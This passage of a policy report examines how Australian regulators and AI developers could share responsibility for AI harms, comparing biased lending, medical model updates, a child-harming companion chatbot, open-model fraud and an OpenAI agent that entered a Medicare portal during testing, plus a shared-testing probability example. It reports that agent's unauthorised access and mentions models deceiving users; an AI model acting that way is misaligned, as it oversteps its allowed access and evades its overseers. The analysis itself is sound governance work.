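| Bias learned in training | The developer for broad patterns; the organisation using the model for its own decisions | The developer knows the training data; the organisation knows whom it accepts and rejects | Yes | Partly, by retraining the model or reviewing decisions |
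| A model update that changes a medical product | The developer, by giving notice; the product firm, by testing again | The developer knows what changed; the firm knows what patients need | Yes | Yes, if the old version is still available, but injuries may last |
| A chatbot that harms a child | The company that runs the chatbot | The same company, from its conversation records | Yes | The company can change the chatbot, but not always repair the harm |
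| An open model used for fraud | Email providers and banks, in most cases | Mainly email providers, banks and victims | Yes | No |
| An agent that causes harm in a developer's own tests | The developer | The developer | Hardly | There is no release to reverse |

If the bank's model turns down too many applicants from one suburb because it learned from decades of unfair decisions, the bank has a bias problem. Retraining the model would help every organisation that uses it, but can't make it fair in every sense. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. For example, the bank could approve the same share of applicants from each suburb, or approve everyone above a certain estimated chance of repaying. If incomes differ between the suburbs, it usually can't do both.

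The choice between those two policies belongs to lending law and a financial regulator. The developer should measure broad biases, reduce those it can and tell its customers about the rest. Lawmakers have found this division hard to write into law. In 2024 Colorado passed an act that required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, then delayed it. In 2026 the state replaced the act with a law that directly addresses how to divide fault, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

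A medical product can become less safe without any action by its maker. Suppose a firm sells a symptom checker that runs on another developer's model, and the developer replaces the model with a version that is better on average but asks patients fewer questions. The product no longer matches the evidence the firm holds for the Therapeutic Goods Administration. The administration should stay in charge, because it can judge whether the new behaviour is safe for patients. But the developer should have to warn the firm and keep the old version running long enough for the firm to test the new one.

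The EU's rule on substantial modification suits this case less well than the call-centre case, because the developer makes the change rather than a company further down the chain. The revised Product Liability Directive fits better. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, it extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software, so an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A model inside a symptom checker is plausibly such a component.

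If a companion chatbot encourages a lonely twelve-year-old to stop seeing friends, the child can't realistically prevent the harm. The company that runs the chatbot can check ages, limit long sessions and notice worrying conversations. The model's developer could make it less manipulative, but can't easily remove every emotionally intense reply without spoiling the fiction it writes for adults. The eSafety Commissioner should therefore lead, as the digital duty of care already suggests. If the developer also runs the chatbot, the commissioner may still need the institute's help to find out whether the fault lies in the model.

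Fraud with an open model is harder to classify because the setting and reversal tests give different answers. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that a phishing email is an ordinary email, which may ask an employee to open a link before a deadline. The malicious part is the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous links are better suited to catching the fraud. But nobody can recall an open model once criminals have it, which is an argument for checking it before release.

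The release decision should depend on how much the model adds to what criminals can already do, which Narayanan and Kapoor call the marginal risk. One more model that writes good emails adds little, but a model that could run an entire fraud, from choosing victims to emptying their accounts, might add a great deal. Such judgments can quickly become outdated, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show. In 2024, two years before the Medicare portal breach, they cited work that found a low marginal risk from open models that help find software flaws.

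The Australian breach is an example of harm from a developer's own tests. Only OpenAI could have confined the agent, and only OpenAI had full records of what it did, so the duty should fall on the developer. The duty also needs careful wording. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes a European reporting duty whose reach depends on one definition, and says OpenAI has not disclosed whether it reported the breach to the AI Office.

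### An invented example of shared testing

The tests help decide who should act on a risk, but someone has to find it first. This example uses invented numbers to compare central and local testing.

Suppose a popular model has a flaw that affects products in ten sectors. A regulator in each sector tests for it, and each test has a 40% chance of finding it. If the regulators don't share their results, four sectors get a warning on average. If the tests also succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten sectors get a warning is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000.

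If the regulators share every finding, one successful test is enough to warn every sector. If misses are independent, the chance that all ten tests miss the flaw is 0.6¹⁰, so the chance that every sector gets a warning is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99.4%.

That result depends largely on the regulators' tests being independent. If all ten use the same test, with the same blind spot, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of a warning stays at 40%. If the tests behave identically half the time and independently the other half, the chance is about 70%. A hub that gives every regulator the same test kit may therefore lose much of the benefit of sharing. It would do better to encourage different methods. For example, some regulators could test in other languages while others work from real complaints.

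Sharing findings also spreads mistakes. If each test has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there, ten tests have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The institute should try to reproduce a finding before it warns everyone, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

Now suppose a flaw is specific to one setting, such as a symptom checker that misses a warning sign only in patients who use insulin. A central test finds it 10% of the time, and the health regulator's test finds it 70% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (0.9 × 0.3), or 73%. The central test adds only three percentage points, while dropping the regulator's test would cut the chance from 73% to 10%.

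The institute can use the same numbers to decide where to spend. Raising the regulator's success rate from 70% to 80% would lift the combined chance to 82%, compared with 76% if the central test's rate rose from 10% to 20%. The institute would therefore do more good here by helping the health regulator improve its test than by improving its own.

The real detection rates are unknown, but the first half of the example is a realistic worry. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that if a few models become dominant, their subtle flaws could appear everywhere. Pooling is most valuable for flaws like these.

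### Regulating models, companies or uses

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where people will use it. Most synthetic biology questions put to a model could come from someone making a vaccine or someone making a weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences against misuse outside the model, where attackers use its output.

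Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they concede that models should refuse to create sexual images of children and that studying models makes sense when people rely too heavily on flawed medical advice. The clinic's patient meant no harm and received bad advice, so the essay's argument doesn't excuse the chatbot's developer. They also want outside testers to look for dangerous abilities, because a developer that searches too well may find a danger it can't fix and then have to admit that it released the model anyway. Their reason for wanting outside testers also supports having an institute like Australia's.

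Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), agrees with much of the essay but rejects blanket statements. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that choosing between them takes care. The five cases support this view. Email filters are the better defence against phishing, but they would not have stopped an agent from entering the Medicare portal.

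Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that safety is a property of models, but they conclude that special rules for frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, whatever model or use is involved. The rules might cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, for example.

They object to rules that depend on a model's properties for two reasons. First, the usual measure, the computing power used in training, may miss dangerous models. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September that year OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Second, some risks do not come from a particular model. For example, a spy might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage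 the company's safety systems.

Rules on uses have different weaknesses. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users probably can't detect the deception and may be its victims. Rules on uses can also reach a surprising number of ordinary businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a 2025 Texas bill could require a company to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm would help decide who saw the ad.

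They compare frontier developers to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they watch the bank as a whole because its products can become risky overnight if it is badly run. The comparison suits a developer that changes its models often and runs them for millions of customers. It fits less well when a company publishes a model's weights, since watching the company afterwards does nothing about the copies people have already downloaded.

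A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting itself into smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat such firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few developers. Cheaper models behind the frontier could also become able to help terrorists. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't know how best to regulate those models, but they think society would need to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

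Newer research makes that gap look more serious. Goemans and colleagues describe how a model can gain abilities after its developer has finished training it, if someone gives it more computing power to work on each answer, connects it to better tools, or combines it with restricted data. In one experiment they cite, extra computation let Qwen3-4B, a small open model, match OpenAI's larger o3-mini. A test before release can therefore underestimate what a model will do later, and the company that improves the model may be too small for any frontier law to cover.

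Goemans and colleagues want to keep rules for models and add rules for systems, companies, agents and cloud providers. A firm whose product makes a model far more capable should take at least some responsibility for the added risk. Several of the researchers work for a frontier developer, which would benefit if other companies took on more of the burden. But their technical point is still valid, and they also want developers to keep monitoring their models after release.

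The debate extends to who should pay for downstream harms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, under government supervision, certify developers that volunteer. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This would reward good practice and spare careful developers from liability for every criminal who uses their models. It could also leave a fraud victim with nobody to sue, since the criminal may be anonymous or abroad. The proposal would therefore be worth adopting only if victims had another source of compensation.

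Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, thinks it is broadly feasible for governments to regulate how AI is used within their countries, but much harder for them to control the development of frontier systems, partly because compliance is hard to verify. Australia can inspect a bank in Sydney more easily than a training run in Texas, even though it has leverage over companies that want Australian customers.

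The debate supports a company-based rule for Australia's planned regulator, while existing regulators stay in charge of uses. Open models need a separate trigger, because the company that publishes a dangerous one may spend far less than $1 billion a year. The trigger could combine spending with training costs or demonstrated abilities, and officials would need to be able to revise it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a measure that works today may not work in a year.

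### Three rules for cases that cross the line

Even under a good division, some cases will fall to two or three agencies. For these cases, a government can name a lead agency, make the agencies share responsibility, or assign each case to a default agency until another accepts it.

A lead agency is the simplest choice when officials can recognise the case in advance. For example, the Therapeutic Goods Administration could lead on every chatbot that counts as a medical device, and ask the institute about the model. The EU's Article 75 similarly assigns many cases to the AI Office. But a lead agency may see only the part it understands, as Services Australia did when it treated OpenAI's email as a report of a software flaw.

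The rule also fails when an incident fits no category. Australia's crisis management framework assigns leaders to particular hazards, but AI incidents don't fit neatly under any of them, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. The article recommends adding AI as a separate category with its own plan. In the National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources promised only to consider how the framework should deal with AI harms. China listed AI security in its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and has national guidelines that set out severity levels and four response phases.

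A separate category would help with a large AI emergency but less with mixed cases, which would still need one agency to repair the damage and another to deal with the developer.

Sharing responsibility keeps every relevant expert involved. This would suit the companion chatbot case, with the eSafety Commissioner looking after the child's safety and the AI regulator examining the model. But each agency may wait for the other to act.

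Companies can share responsibility more easily than agencies can. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that joint and several liability may be appropriate for harms that don't depend on the setting, such as generating child sexual abuse material. A victim can then recover the full amount from any responsible company, leaving the companies to dispute their shares. Each company has a reason to prevent the harm because it might have to pay for all of it. Agencies lack this incentive because none of them pays the victim if they all do nothing.

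A default owner solves that problem by making one body responsible from the start. That body would keep the records safe, contact the company, warn other agencies and look for a permanent owner. It could hand over the case only after another agency accepted it in writing. This would work even for an incident nobody had foreseen, because officials could act before they agreed on what kind of incident it was.

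Agencies might leave their most difficult cases with the default owner. A deadline would help, such as giving an agency three working days from a request to accept the case or explain its refusal, after which a senior official would decide. The default owner would also need enough staff to handle the cases that no other agency would take.

The best arrangement is probably to give each familiar type of case a lead agency, assign everything else to a default agency, and require all agencies to share information. Financial regulators would lead on biased lending, the Therapeutic Goods Administration on medical updates, and the eSafety Commissioner on chatbots that harm children. Fraud would stay with the agencies that already pursue it, whether or not the criminal used AI. The planned regulator would lead on harm from frontier companies' own tests.

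Until that regulator exists, the AI Safety Institute is the natural default owner. It can't compel a company to hand over its logs, but it can ask for them on the first day and find an agency that has the power to demand them.
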